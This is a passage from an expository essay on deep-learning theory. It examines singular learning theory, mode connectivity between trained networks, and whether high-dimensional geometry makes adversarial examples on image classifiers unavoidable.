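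These results make a preference for low λ plausible, but they apply only to idealised or local versions of training. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but its connection to stages in ordinary training as conjectural. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the same ideas to grokking. A direct test would be to take a small network with several known solutions, train it thousands of times, and compare the frequency of each solution with its share of the posterior.

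The preference for solutions with lower λ may appear only with a lot of data. Suppose one minimum has loss w² and another, equally good, has loss 100,000,000w⁴. The second has the lower λ, but its region is larger only when ε is below 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to roughly 100 million examples. With fewer examples, the Bayesian learner prefers the solution with the higher λ. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, an online essay, similarly argues that because networks have so many weights, the errors in the approximation could be enormous for realistic amounts of data. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) works towards results with λ that hold for finite samples.

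### Simple for the network or simple in the world?

Even if training did favour low λ, solutions with low λ would also have to be the ones that work on new data. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that nothing in the theory guarantees this. His example is a learner with 15 weights that computes polynomials:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

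The only training example is the point (1, 1), which x² and x⁴ both fit. Skalse claims that x⁴ has the lower λ because more changes to the weights leave the function unchanged, so the learner prefers the more complicated function.

This particular example doesn't work under Watanabe's rules. Near either polynomial, the expected loss behaves like a sum of five squared errors, one for each coefficient, and no two coefficients share a weight. Each error adds 1/2 to λ whether the correct coefficient is 0 or 1, so λ is 5/2 for both polynomials. Only the multiplicity differs, at 9 for x² and 7 for x⁴, which slightly favours x².

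The general point still holds, because other learners do have the bias that Skalse describes. One example is f(x) = vx² + (1 − w³)x⁴. It computes x⁴ when v = w = 0, where the loss behaves like v² + w⁶ and λ = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. It computes x² when v = w = 1, where λ = 1. The lower λ biases this learner towards x⁴, and every theorem of singular learning theory applies to it.

Skalse says the theory abstracts away from the parameter–function map, the rule that determines which function each weight setting computes. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected that λ depends on that map. He is right, since changing the map in the examples above changed λ. But the theorems hold for *any* suitable map, so working out which functions have a low λ in a neural network requires facts about neural networks that the theorems don't provide.

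Daniel Murfet, a co-author of Lau et al. and Hoogland et al., separated two questions in the discussion of *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. The first is how models with so many weights can generalise well at all. He thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering this, subject to doubts about finite data and gradient descent. The second is why neural networks in particular do generalise well on natural data, and he agrees that the theory doesn't yet explain this. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism. According to the summary of a talk called *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, the theory explains why neural networks generalise, which is a stronger claim than Murfet's answer supports.

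Murfet does think the theory makes the second question more precise, by turning it into why neural networks have a low λ on natural data. Skalse prefers to study volume directly. In his account, a randomly chosen weight setting is exponentially more likely to compute a simple function than a complicated one. A function is simple in this sense if a short program can compute it. If the probability halved with every extra bit of program, a function that needed 20 more bits would be about a million times less likely. Skalse adds that gradient descent behaves roughly like picking randomly from the weight settings that fit the data. His explanation therefore also relies on training resembling sampling, and he considers the Bayesian objection to singular learning theory less serious than Murfet does.

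Skalse's volume is the share of all weight settings that compute a function, while λ describes how fast the volume of nearly correct settings close to a minimum shrinks as the allowed error falls. The two measures may still agree in neural networks, where both Skalse and his critics expect low λ to go with simplicity. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) notes that a model is more singular when the true function is simpler relative to the model. For example, a linear unit with 100 incoming weights and one outgoing weight computes the zero function if either the outgoing weight or all the incoming weights are zero. When the true function is zero, λ is 1/2, and for any other linear function it is 50.

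One commenter used this kind of redundancy to argue that networks favour functions a smaller network could compute. If a network with three units generates the data, a network with four has a spare unit and many equivalent ways to leave it unused, which lowers λ. Skalse answered that this helps only if small networks are a good match for whatever produces real data. Whether they are is an empirical question that no theorem about weight space can settle.

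## What does it explain that good solutions are connected?

Singular learning theory describes the region around a single minimum, whereas mode connectivity is about how separate minima are related. For many networks, researchers have found low-loss paths between the final weights of separate training runs.

### Lakes, passes and barriers

Write L(w) for the loss at weights w, and Ω(c) = {w : L(w) ≤ c} for the sublevel set at height c. Two networks w_A and w_B are connected at height c if some continuous path φ from w_A to w_B stays inside Ω(c). The barrier along a path is how far its highest point rises above the worse of its two ends:

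barrier(φ) = max over t of L(φ(t)) − max(L(w_A), L(w_B))

In the earlier example of two valleys, every path between them has a barrier of at least 0.3, the length of the shallower valley's bar. Two solutions w_A and w_B are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero on the straight path (1 − t)w_A + t·w_B.

Connectedness is a topological property of the sublevel set, so any continuous change of coordinates with a continuous inverse preserves it. It therefore passes the rescaling test, but linear connectivity does not. In the one-unit network of Dinh and colleagues, the curve w₁w₂ = 1 joins the equivalent settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) at zero loss, but at (5.5, 0.55), the midpoint of the straight line between them, the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² is about 4.1.

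### From a theorem to trained curves

Freeman and Bruna (2016), in *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization*, proved that if the sublevel set Ω(c) is connected at every height c, every strict local minimum is also a global minimum. If a strict local minimum had a higher loss than some other point, both points would belong to the sublevel set at the minimum's height, so a path inside the set would join them. But the loss rises as soon as a path leaves a strict local minimum, which takes the path outside the set. The converse doesn't hold, because a loss can have several separate, equally low minima.

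They also showed that sublevel sets of ReLU networks are not connected in general, but become connected as the networks get wider. With one hidden layer of m units, any two networks with loss at most c are joined by a path on which the loss never exceeds the larger of c and ε. The term ε shrinks at the rate m^(−1/n), where n is the number of inputs. With two inputs, halving ε takes four times as many units. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, it takes 2^3072 times as many, so the theorem can't explain why networks of ordinary width are connected.

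Freeman and Bruna also searched for paths between pairs of trained networks. They trained a new network starting from a point on the straight line between the pair, then repeated this on each half until no segment went above a chosen loss threshold. This connected every pair they tried, apart from a counterexample they had built. As they lowered the threshold, the paths became longer and needed more intermediate networks. They point out that two networks may still be connected even if the search fails to find a path.

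Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, found much simpler paths. One kind consists of two straight segments that meet at a bend θ:

φ(t) = 2(tθ + (0.5 − t)w_A) for t up to 0.5

φ(t) = 2((t − 0.5)w_B + (1 − t)θ) for t from 0.5

The two trained networks stay fixed. Each step picks a random t between 0 and 1, computes the loss at φ(t) and moves θ to lower it. The other kind of path is a smooth curve, (1 − t)²w_A + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w_B, trained in the same way.

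For a 164-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, the training loss and the test error were nearly constant along both kinds of path. But along straight lines between networks trained on CIFAR-10, the test error rose to 90% for VGG-16, which is chance level, and to 80% and 66% for two kinds of ResNet.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) independently made the same discovery in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*. They adapted a method from quantum chemistry that starts with a straight line and bends it into a low-loss path by inserting and optimising intermediate points.

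The networks along these paths differ in the functions they compute, not just in their weights. Garipov and colleagues combined the predictions of one endpoint with those of a network at position t along the path. From t = 0.4 onwards, this pair made as few errors as the pair of endpoints, which wouldn't happen if the network at t = 0.4 computed the same function as the first endpoint.

*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) reports that the code released by Garipov and colleagues contains an error and that their method doesn't always produce a valid low-loss path. Tian and colleagues (2026) have connected a wider range of image classifiers with a newer method that moves one network towards the other layer by layer, so the general finding that good solutions are connected doesn't depend on that code.

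### Straight lines and swapped neurons

One reason for barriers on straight lines is that the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Consider a network with two ReLU units,

f(x) = a₁ReLU(w₁x) + a₂ReLU(w₂x)

and two training examples, x = 1 and x = −1, both with target 1. Network A has w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and both outgoing weights equal to 1, so it computes |x| and has zero loss. Network B is the same with its two units swapped. Halfway along the straight line between A and B, both incoming weights are zero, the output is zero, and the mean squared error is 1.

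On any path from A to B, straight or curved, w₁ goes from 1 to −1 and must pass through zero. At that point only the second unit can respond, and it responds to at most one of the two inputs. The output for at least one input is therefore 0 instead of 1, which makes the loss at least 1/2. So A and B lie in separate lakes at any height below 1/2.

A third unit with outgoing weight zero removes the barrier:

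- Set the third unit's incoming weight to 1. This changes nothing, because its outgoing weight is zero.
- Gradually transfer the first unit's outgoing weight to the third. The output stays the same, because the two units now respond identically.
- The first unit is now idle. Set its incoming weight to −1 and let it take over from the second unit.
- The second unit is now idle. Set its incoming weight to 1 and let it take over from the third.

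The first two units have swapped roles while the loss stayed at zero, so adding one unit has connected the two separate regions of zero loss. The straight line between A and B still crosses a loss barrier, but relabelling B's neurons to match A's removes it.

Entezari and colleagues (2021) hypothesised that such relabelling could bring separately trained networks into the same linearly connected region. Yunis (2026) reports in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* that Ainsworth and colleagues (2022) found this works for wide networks but not for standard ResNets. Yao and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of such alignment in mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only some of their parts. Matching more than two networks in pairs can be inconsistent, because mapping neurons from network A to B to C and back to A may not return each neuron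 to its original place. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, avoids this by aligning all the networks to one shared ordering before averaging their weights.

Relabelling isn't necessary if the networks share the start of their training. Frankle and colleagues (2020) trained a network for a short time, copied it, and trained the copies on different random batches. If they made the copies late enough, the final networks were linearly connected. Yunis notes that the final networks are about as far from each other as from the point where they split, so closeness alone doesn't explain the connection.

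Yunis trained many copies instead of two and sampled random weighted averages of the final weights. When the copies split late enough, these averages almost always had lower training loss than the nearest trained network. Low loss on the lines between pairs wouldn't guarantee this, since a loss can be low along all three sides of a triangle but high in the middle.

Yunis also found that the copies got different training examples right, and concluded that they are not similar functions. But the measure exaggerates the differences because it counts the examples that *all* the copies get right, and adding copies can only lower that number. If 20 networks each got 90% of examples right and made errors independently, all 20 would be right on only about 12%.

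Yunis suggests that networks are linearly connected because they share their top singular vectors, the directions in which a weight matrix stretches its inputs most. In larger networks, including transformers, copies that shared their early training were linearly connected and had a small number of these vectors in common. Networks without that common start had neither property, even when their later training was the same. But the common start could independently produce both the shared vectors and the low barrier. One test would be to match the neurons of two wide networks with different starts. Relabelling neurons reorders the entries of the singular vectors, so if Yunis is right, the vectors should agree once matching has removed the barrier.

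### Why would minima be connected at all?

The example with three units shows how spare capacity can connect solutions. Kuditipudi and colleagues (2019) used a similar idea for networks that are dropout-stable, meaning that one can remove about half the units in each layer and rescale the rest with only a slight rise in the loss. For one hidden layer and a loss that is convex in the network's output, as the usual losses are, the argument goes roughly as follows.

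- Reduce the outgoing weights of network A's dispensable half to zero while rescaling the others. The output is linear in the outgoing weights, so the loss on this straight path is never higher than at its worse end.
- Give the idle units the incoming weights of the half that network B needs.
- Transfer the outgoing weights from A's units to B's. By the same convexity, the loss stays below that of the worse of the two reduced networks.
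- Use the units that are now idle to rebuild the rest of B. (Idle units can also put the neurons in the right order, as in the example.)

If removing half the units raises the loss by at most 0.01 in each network, the barrier along the path is at most 0.01. Huang and Deng describe a stronger theorem by Nguyen, which states that every sublevel set of the training loss is connected in sufficiently overparameterised deep networks with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU. All the global minima therefore form one connected set.

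Huang and Deng attribute these connected valleys to two symmetries, the rescaling of weights and the reordering of neurons. Rescaling produces continuous curves of equally good solutions, but reordering produces separate copies, and the two-unit example shows that these can lie in separate low-loss regions. Both symmetries relate only networks that compute the same function, whereas networks along the paths of Garipov and colleagues compute different functions, so symmetry can't be the whole explanation. In the argument from dropout stability, spare units make the connection possible.

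### A property that good and bad networks share

If nearly all low-loss solutions are connected, their connectedness can't explain why one generalises better than another. Garipov and colleagues mention follow-up work in which Gotmare and colleagues (2018) connected networks trained with different batch sizes, optimisers, learning rate schedules, weight decay and data augmentation. Many of these choices affect how well a network generalises, but none prevented a connection.

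Connectedness can't explain why these networks generalise at all, either. The networks that Tan and colleagues trained first on random labels and then on the true ones fitted the true labels but generalised badly. In a network wide enough for Nguyen's theorem to apply, such solutions lie in the same piece of the sublevel set as good ones. The training loss therefore stays low along some path from a good network to a bad one, while the error on new data rises. The argument from spare units also makes no assumption about the labels, so networks with enough spare units are connected even when all the training labels are random.

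Yao and colleagues found a path that keeps the training loss low without preserving quality. They connected two diffusion models that generate pictures of flowers, moving the weights a few layers at a time and retraining after each move. The training loss stayed below 0.04 along the path, but the test loss peaked at 0.15 and ended at about 0.04. They also generated 1,000 images from each of 41 networks along the path. By a standard measure of image quality, the networks in the middle were generally worse than those at the ends.

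They also connected two small contrastive transformer models, which learn to match photographs with captions. Along the connecting path, the training loss stayed below 0.09 and training accuracy never fell below 95%. When they applied the method of Draxler and colleagues to the same pair, the loss rose to 6.69 and accuracy fell to 5%. This illustrates Freeman and Bruna's warning, since someone using only the older method might have concluded that the models were not connected. Yao and colleagues tested only one pair of each kind, so the experiments don't show how common such connections are. They describe earlier work as limited to classifiers, although Freeman and Bruna had already connected small networks for polynomial regression.

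*Categorical Invariants of Learning Dynamics* (Tamim, 2025) claims that the topology of training paths predicts generalisation. Two paths with the same ends are homotopic if one can be continuously deformed into the other with the ends held fixed. In a reported experiment with 100 networks, test accuracy varied by less than 0.5 percentage points within a class of homotopic paths, and by more than 3 points between classes. But Tamim's definition lets the deformation pass through any weight settings, including those with high loss. All paths with the same ends are then homotopic, so the seven classes Tamim reports can't exist. The underlying conjecture also compares paths that end at identical weights, but such paths must give the same test error, whatever their shape.

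Connectedness is a better candidate for explaining why training rarely gets stuck. By Freeman and Bruna's theorem, a network whose sublevel sets are all connected has no strict local minimum above the global one. This is an explanation by constraint, but it does not rule out getting stuck in flat regions. Suppose all three incoming weights in the example above are positive, and the network outputs 1 for x = 1 and 0 for x = −1. The loss is 1/2, but the gradient is zero because no unit responds to x = −1, so gradient descent stops there. One could still reduce one unit's outgoing weight to zero while the others compensate, make its incoming weight negative, and then lower the loss.

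Width could also help training for reasons unrelated to connectedness. If incoming weights start with random signs, the chance that all of them have the same sign is 1 in 4 with three units, but only about 1 in 500,000 with 20. Width is therefore a confounder, because it makes this trap rare and also tends to connect the sublevel sets. The experiments with trained networks can't separate the two effects, because they connect solutions that training had already found and provide little evidence about where it might have got stuck.

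Linear connectivity is also said to explain why averaging the weights of several fine-tuned networks often works. For two networks, this is close to a restatement, because their average is the midpoint of the line between them, so if the loss is low along the whole line, it is low at the average. A real explanation would have to account for why the loss is low along the line, as Yunis tries to do with singular vectors.

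### When networks are not connected

Linear connectivity is more informative when it fails. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model are often linearly connected, but Juneja and colleagues (2022) found exceptions among text classifiers. The classifiers fell into clusters, with low barriers within each cluster and high barriers between them. Tests with specially constructed sentences showed that one cluster behaved much as if word order didn't matter, while another relied on rules of thumb about syntax.

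Lubana and colleagues (2023) found no simple low-loss paths between image classifiers that relied on different features of the input, such as the object itself or an artificial cue that matched the label. They argue that if two networks are not linearly connected, even after allowing for symmetries such as the order of the neurons, they must make their predictions in different ways. The allowance is necessary because networks A and B above use exactly the same method and still have a barrier between them.

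These barriers are evidence of a difference in strategy, but they don't seem to explain it. A barrier is a relation between two networks, and a classifier that ignores word order would still ignore it if nobody had trained the other classifier. More plausibly, the difference in strategy explains the barrier. If two networks rely on different features, averaging their weights may disrupt both sets of features and so raise the loss.

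The landscape might still help to explain how a network *acquired* its strategy. Once training enters one basin, the surrounding barrier could keep the network from learning the other strategy. One could test this by fine-tuning copies from several points in each basin, with the same data and settings, and checking whether the final strategy depends on the basin. But networks in different basins already use different features, so these could explain the result instead of the barrier. It would be cleaner to lower the barrier without changing the network's initial features, perhaps by adding spare units, and check whether training then moves to the other strategy more often.

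Whether there is a barrier also depends on which loss one measures. Zhao and colleagues (2020) connected ordinary networks to networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network. They found a barrier in the loss on these altered inputs, the adversarial loss, even though a path can keep the loss on unaltered inputs low. An ordinary network already has a high adversarial loss, so it can't lie in the same region of low adversarial loss as a robust one. The barrier means the adversarial loss rises even higher somewhere between them.

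This shows that the ordinary loss landscape can hide differences in robustness, since a path that is flat in one landscape can cross a ridge in the other. Other paths from an ordinary network to a robust one might still go around the ridge. The ridge also doesn't explain why the ordinary network is vulnerable, because that network is already vulnerable at its end of the path. A geometric explanation of the vulnerability would have to be about the space of inputs rather than the space of weights.

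## Does high-dimensional geometry make adversarial examples unavoidable?

An image is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where volume is distributed very differently than in three dimensions. Some researchers have used a mathematical fact about such spaces, called concentration of measure, to argue that any classifier with even a small error rate must have errors close to most of its inputs. If this holds for real images, better training can remove adversarial examples only by removing nearly all errors.

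### A small cap is close to everything

The squared coordinates of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√n. When n is large, each coordinate is close to normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√n, which is about 0.045 in 500 dimensions.

On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, a cap is the set of points whose first coordinate is above some height. The first coordinate of a random point is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√500. A normal variable is more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 1% of the time, so the cap that holds 1% of the surface begins at a height of 2.33/√500, or about 0.10. A typical point has a first coordinate near zero, so it is only about 0.10 from the cap, although two random points are about 1.41 apart. On a sphere of radius 1 in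 three dimensions, a cap with 1% of the surface begins at a height of 0.98, and a point on the equator is 1.27 from it.

Suppose a classifier gets exactly the points in this cap wrong. It is right 99% of the time, yet half of all points are within 0.10 of an error and 99% are within about 0.21. Arranging the errors differently doesn't help. According to an isoperimetric inequality, a cap is on average further from the rest of the sphere than any other set of the same size. For any classifier with error rate μ on the sphere, therefore,

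average distance to the nearest error ≲ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Reducing the error rate increases this distance slowly. With one error in ten million, the limit is still only 0.23.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this on artificial data in 500 dimensions. The two classes were concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. But when they searched along the surface of the inner sphere, where the true class stays the same, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

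They also trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data. When the error rate was high enough to measure, the nearest errors were about as far away as the theorem allows, so the networks were nearly as robust as possible for their error rates.

One of the three designs shows how a network can classify almost every point correctly and still have errors nearby. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1, where z is a rotated copy of the input. The network makes no errors exactly when every α lies between 1/1.3², about 0.59, and 1. At a random point on the inner sphere, each z² is about 1/500, so the sum is close to the average of the α's and no single α matters much. Moving the point towards an axis whose α is above 1 gives that α more weight and can push the sum over 1, across the boundary. After training on a million points, most of the 500 α's were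 outside that range (the paper gives both 325 and 394), although the estimated error rate was at most 10⁻¹¹.

With an unlimited supply of fresh training points, all the α's ended up within the range and the network had no adversarial examples, so high dimension doesn't make them unavoidable here. A classifier that compared an input's length with 1.15 would also classify every point correctly, even after any change smaller than 0.15. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a modest amount of data is enough to build a nearly perfect robust classifier for the two spheres.

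The theorem explains why a classifier's errors, if it makes any, must be close to most points, but not why it makes errors at all. The distances in this experiment are also less striking than they seem, because 0.18 is more than half the 0.3 gap between the classes, whereas the changes that fool image classifiers are usually too small to see.

### Theorems for any classifier

Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar theorem for images whose n pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so that together they form a cube. The classifier can be any function that assigns at most half the cube to the class in question. Let U be the highest probability density of that class, on a scale where evenly spread images have a density of 1. With probability at least

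1 − U × e^(−2πε²)/(2πε)

a random image from the class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within a straight-line distance of ε. For evenly spread images and ε = 1, this is more than 99.9%. A distance of 1 is very small in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, where two random points are about 22.6 apart.

The guarantee weakens quickly as U grows. Suppose the images of a class are spread evenly over half the range of every pixel value. They fill only 1/2³⁰⁷² of the cube, so U is 2³⁰⁷², and the theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18.4. Two random images from this class are only 11.3 apart. If images lie exactly on a surface with fewer dimensions than the cube, U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to thicken the surface, which makes U finite, though it may still be enormous.

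Shafahi and colleagues also doubt that the number of dimensions is what matters. Replacing every pixel of a handwritten digit with a b×b block of identical pixels multiplies the number of dimensions by b². They prove that the distance at which adversarial examples become unavoidable then grows by a factor of b, exactly as the distances between images do. In their experiment, classifiers for CIFAR-10 were much easier to fool than classifiers for digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels, even though the enlarged digits have slightly more dimensions. They attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs, which lowers U. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the strength of the attack and the measure of distance. When the limit is a change of 8/255 to any pixel value, as is usual for CIFAR-10, the formula above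 does not guarantee that adversarial examples exist, even for evenly spread images.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, make a different assumption. They suppose that a smooth function, the generator, turns d independent normal random numbers into an image. If the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input, and no class makes up more than half the images, then a change of length at most η is enough to alter the classifier's answer for at least

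1 − √(π/2) × e^(−η²/(2L²))

of all images. For η = 2L, this is 83%. After rescaling, a typical image has a length of about √d, so with L = 1 the change is 20% of the image's length when d = 100 but only 2% when d = 10,000. The altered image is also one that the generator could have produced.

To compare this with real networks, Fawzi and colleagues trained generators with d = 100. The table shows the size of change, as a share of the image vector's length, that is enough to alter the network's answer for a quarter of the images.

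| | SVHN, ResNet-101 | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed by the theorem | 36% | 10% | 10% |
| Found among images the generator can produce | 3.1% | 0.59% | 0.83% |
| Found among all images | 1.4% | 0.02% | 0.2% |

Changes 500 times smaller than the theorem's limit fooled the ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, made the network ten times as robust, but changes 50 times smaller than the limit still fooled it. Fawzi and colleagues suspect that the limit is too high because they estimated the generator's smoothness cautiously. As it stands, the theorem explains very little of these networks' vulnerability.

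### Are real images concentrated?

Prescott, Zhang and Evans estimated concentration without assuming a formula for the data. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) describes their search for a set that contains about 5% of CIFAR-10 images but has few others within 8/255 of it at every pixel. They considered only sets on one side of a flat boundary. The best one contained 5.2% of test images, and 6.3% were either in it or within 8/255 of it. A classifier that made errors only in that set would be robust on the other 93.7%. The set found by an earlier method covered 18.1% of images when expanded by the same distance.

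For comparison, a highly robust network from 2023 resists attack on about 71% of CIFAR-10 test images. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not the main cause of vulnerability on the data sets they tested. Gilmer and colleagues found a similar gap for handwritten digits. An ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3 from the digits, but the researchers constructed a set containing 1% of the digits at an average distance of 6.59.

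These sets show only that the geometry permits a robust classifier, and training may be unable to find one. The limit on robustness may also be lower than 93.7%. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the errors of leading classifiers tend to fall on images whose correct label is uncertain. Restricting the analysis to error sets of that kind can lower the limit but cannot raise it.

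*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) avoids assumptions about images by applying the isoperimetric inequality to noise. Repeatedly adding normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of one image produces normally distributed copies. If a network misclassifies 1% of these copies, at least half of them are within 2.33σ of an error. For σ = 0.1 and 3,072 pixel values, that distance is 0.23, while the noise has a length of about 5.5.

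The figure of 2.33σ is only an estimate of the distance from the original image to the nearest error, and it assumes a flat decision boundary. In two examples with other error rates, similar estimates were 0.081 and 0.246, while the nearest errors found were at 0.159 and 0.189 respectively. This link between errors in noise and adversarial examples is the strongest argument for concentration as an explanation, because both are measurable weaknesses of the same network. The paper also reports that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 helped mainly by reducing errors in noise. However, we would still need to explain why networks make errors in noise.

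### Would people be fooled too?

The theorems of Shafahi and colleagues and of Fawzi and colleagues apply to any classifier, including a person. If real images met the theorems' assumptions well enough to guarantee imperceptible adversarial examples, people would be vulnerable to them too. Human robustness would therefore be evidence that real images don't meet the assumptions that well. Fawzi and colleagues likewise say that if human vision is robust, natural images can't come from a smooth generator with a very large latent dimension d.

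One reply is that people may be less robust than they seem, because they could have adversarial examples that nobody knows how to find. Researchers can calculate which small change to an image will most affect a network, but they can't do this for a brain. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) write cautiously that networks are much less robust than human vision, or at least that the changes that fool networks don't fool people.

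Another reply, from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), distinguishes theorems about inputs where the classifier's answer changes from theorems about inputs where the answer is wrong. Shafahi and colleagues prove the first kind. If a small change really turned a 3 into an 8, a perfect classifier would change its answer, and so would a person. The theorem is therefore compatible with human robustness, but it doesn't explain why networks fail where people don't.

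Fawzi and colleagues also point out that their theorem limits the size of a change, not how visible it is. A change of 10% of an image's length may be easy to see, so their result for CIFAR-10 doesn't imply that people are vulnerable to invisible changes or explain why networks are.

### Directions that lead away from the data

Other accounts start from the fact that images fill very little of the space around them. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the CIFAR-10 images of one class vary in only about 20 dimensions out of 3,072. If those images lie on a 20-dimensional surface, 3,052 independent directions lead off it (its codimension). Salvatore and colleagues cite Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) for the idea that this difference in dimension causes adversarial examples. A network has no training examples off the surface from which to learn how to behave there.

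A linear classifier can be vulnerable to small changes in coordinates that never vary in the data. Suppose its inputs have 3,072 coordinates. The first is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the rest are always zero. The gradient for each weight is proportional to its coordinate, so training never changes the other 3,071 weights. If they start at 0.05 or −0.05 and the first weight ends at 1, the classifier gets every example in the data right. But changing each unused coordinate by just 0.0066, using the sign of its weight to push the output towards the wrong class, moves the output by slightly more than 1 and changes the answer. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the output by only about 0.02.

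The first layer of a fully connected network behaves in the same way if the data lie in a flat subspace and nothing else changes the weights. Melamed and colleagues (2023) analysed trained two-layer ReLU networks on data of this kind, and *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) lists their result among the proofs that such networks have adversarial examples. In the linear example, high codimension allows small adversarial changes but does not make them unavoidable. If the unused weights were zero, the classifier would be just as accurate and would tolerate any change shorter than 1. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights, would bring the classifier closer to this.

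Shamir and Melamed (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, describe how this might happen on a curved surface. In their model, the training images are like dots on a sheet of paper. Early in training, the decision boundary moves until it lies very close to the whole sheet. It then slowly forms shallow bulges, so that it passes just above the sheet at one class and just below it at the other. The shortest way across the boundary is therefore straight off the sheet, which explains why the changes can be so small and why they look like noise rather than like the other class.

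On this account, a network can have adversarial examples even if its error rate on real images is exactly zero, because the errors lie where no real images do. The table above gives some support to this. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, a change had to be about 30 times as large when the altered image had to be one the generator could produce. (The generator only approximates the surface of real images, so this factor is rough.)

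But leaving the surface can't be the whole explanation. Salvatore and colleagues cite Stutz and colleagues (2019), who also found adversarial examples on the surface. The errors that Gilmer and colleagues found were also on the data's surface, which had a codimension of only 1.

### Mislabelled images that teach the right answer

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) proposed that adversarial examples come from features that help classify images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) explains the idea using medical scans. A feature is robust if it still indicates the correct class after a small adversarial change, and non-robust if the change makes it indicate another class. People generally can't recognise non-robust features, which look like noise when isolated.

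*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes their main experiment, which went roughly as follows. For each training image, such as a dog, they chose another class at random, such as cat. They altered the image slightly so that a trained network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on the altered images and tested it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

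The new network generalised to the ordinary images. Since the visible shapes in its training data were unrelated to the labels, it must have learned from the small changes. In a stricter version, the new label depended on the original class, so every dog might be labelled "cat". A network that relied on visible shapes would then misclassify ordinary images, but the new network still generalised to them.

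The linear example can't reproduce this result. If the alterations use only the 3,071 unused coordinates, a new classifier learns to use those coordinates. They are all zero in ordinary data, so the classifier does no better than chance there. A purely geometric account therefore also requires that the directions in which networks are vulnerable carry information about the class in real images.

With a small change to the example, a classifier trained on the altered and relabelled data would learn something that works on ordinary data. Suppose each of the 3,071 coordinates is 0.01 for one class and −0.01 for the other, plus random variation with a standard deviation of 0.2. A single coordinate identifies the class only 52% of the time, but the sum of all of them does so 99.7% of the time. Changing each coordinate by 0.02 towards the other class makes the sum usually indicate that class instead.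 The geometry is still simple, since the data extend a little way in many directions and the classes differ slightly in each. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) makes the related point that rotating the coordinates can spread a signal so thinly that it looks like many weak, non-robust features.

The two accounts disagree about whether the vulnerable directions carry real information or are left over from random starting weights, but they could both be partly right. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that both kinds exist, and calls adversarial examples that don't use non-robust features "adversarial bugs". The relabelling experiment shows that some of the changes carry useful information, but not that all of them do. Researchers could repeat it with changes restricted to directions off the surface. If the new network did no better than chance on ordinary images, those changes would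 be bugs.

### The size of a class region

Salvatore and colleagues propose a new geometric cause and compare it with the older accounts. They consider all the inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, and measure how many dimensions this region fills. To sample the region, they start from random noise and adjust it until the network is confident. They then calculate the participation ratio,

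(Σλ)²/Σλ²

where the λ's are the variances of the samples along their principal axes. Two equal variances and a third of zero give a ratio of 2.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real images of a class. Among 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower ratios, down to about 250 for the most robust. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that a class region that fills nearly the whole space is close to every image, and that networks can't become robust until these regions shrink.

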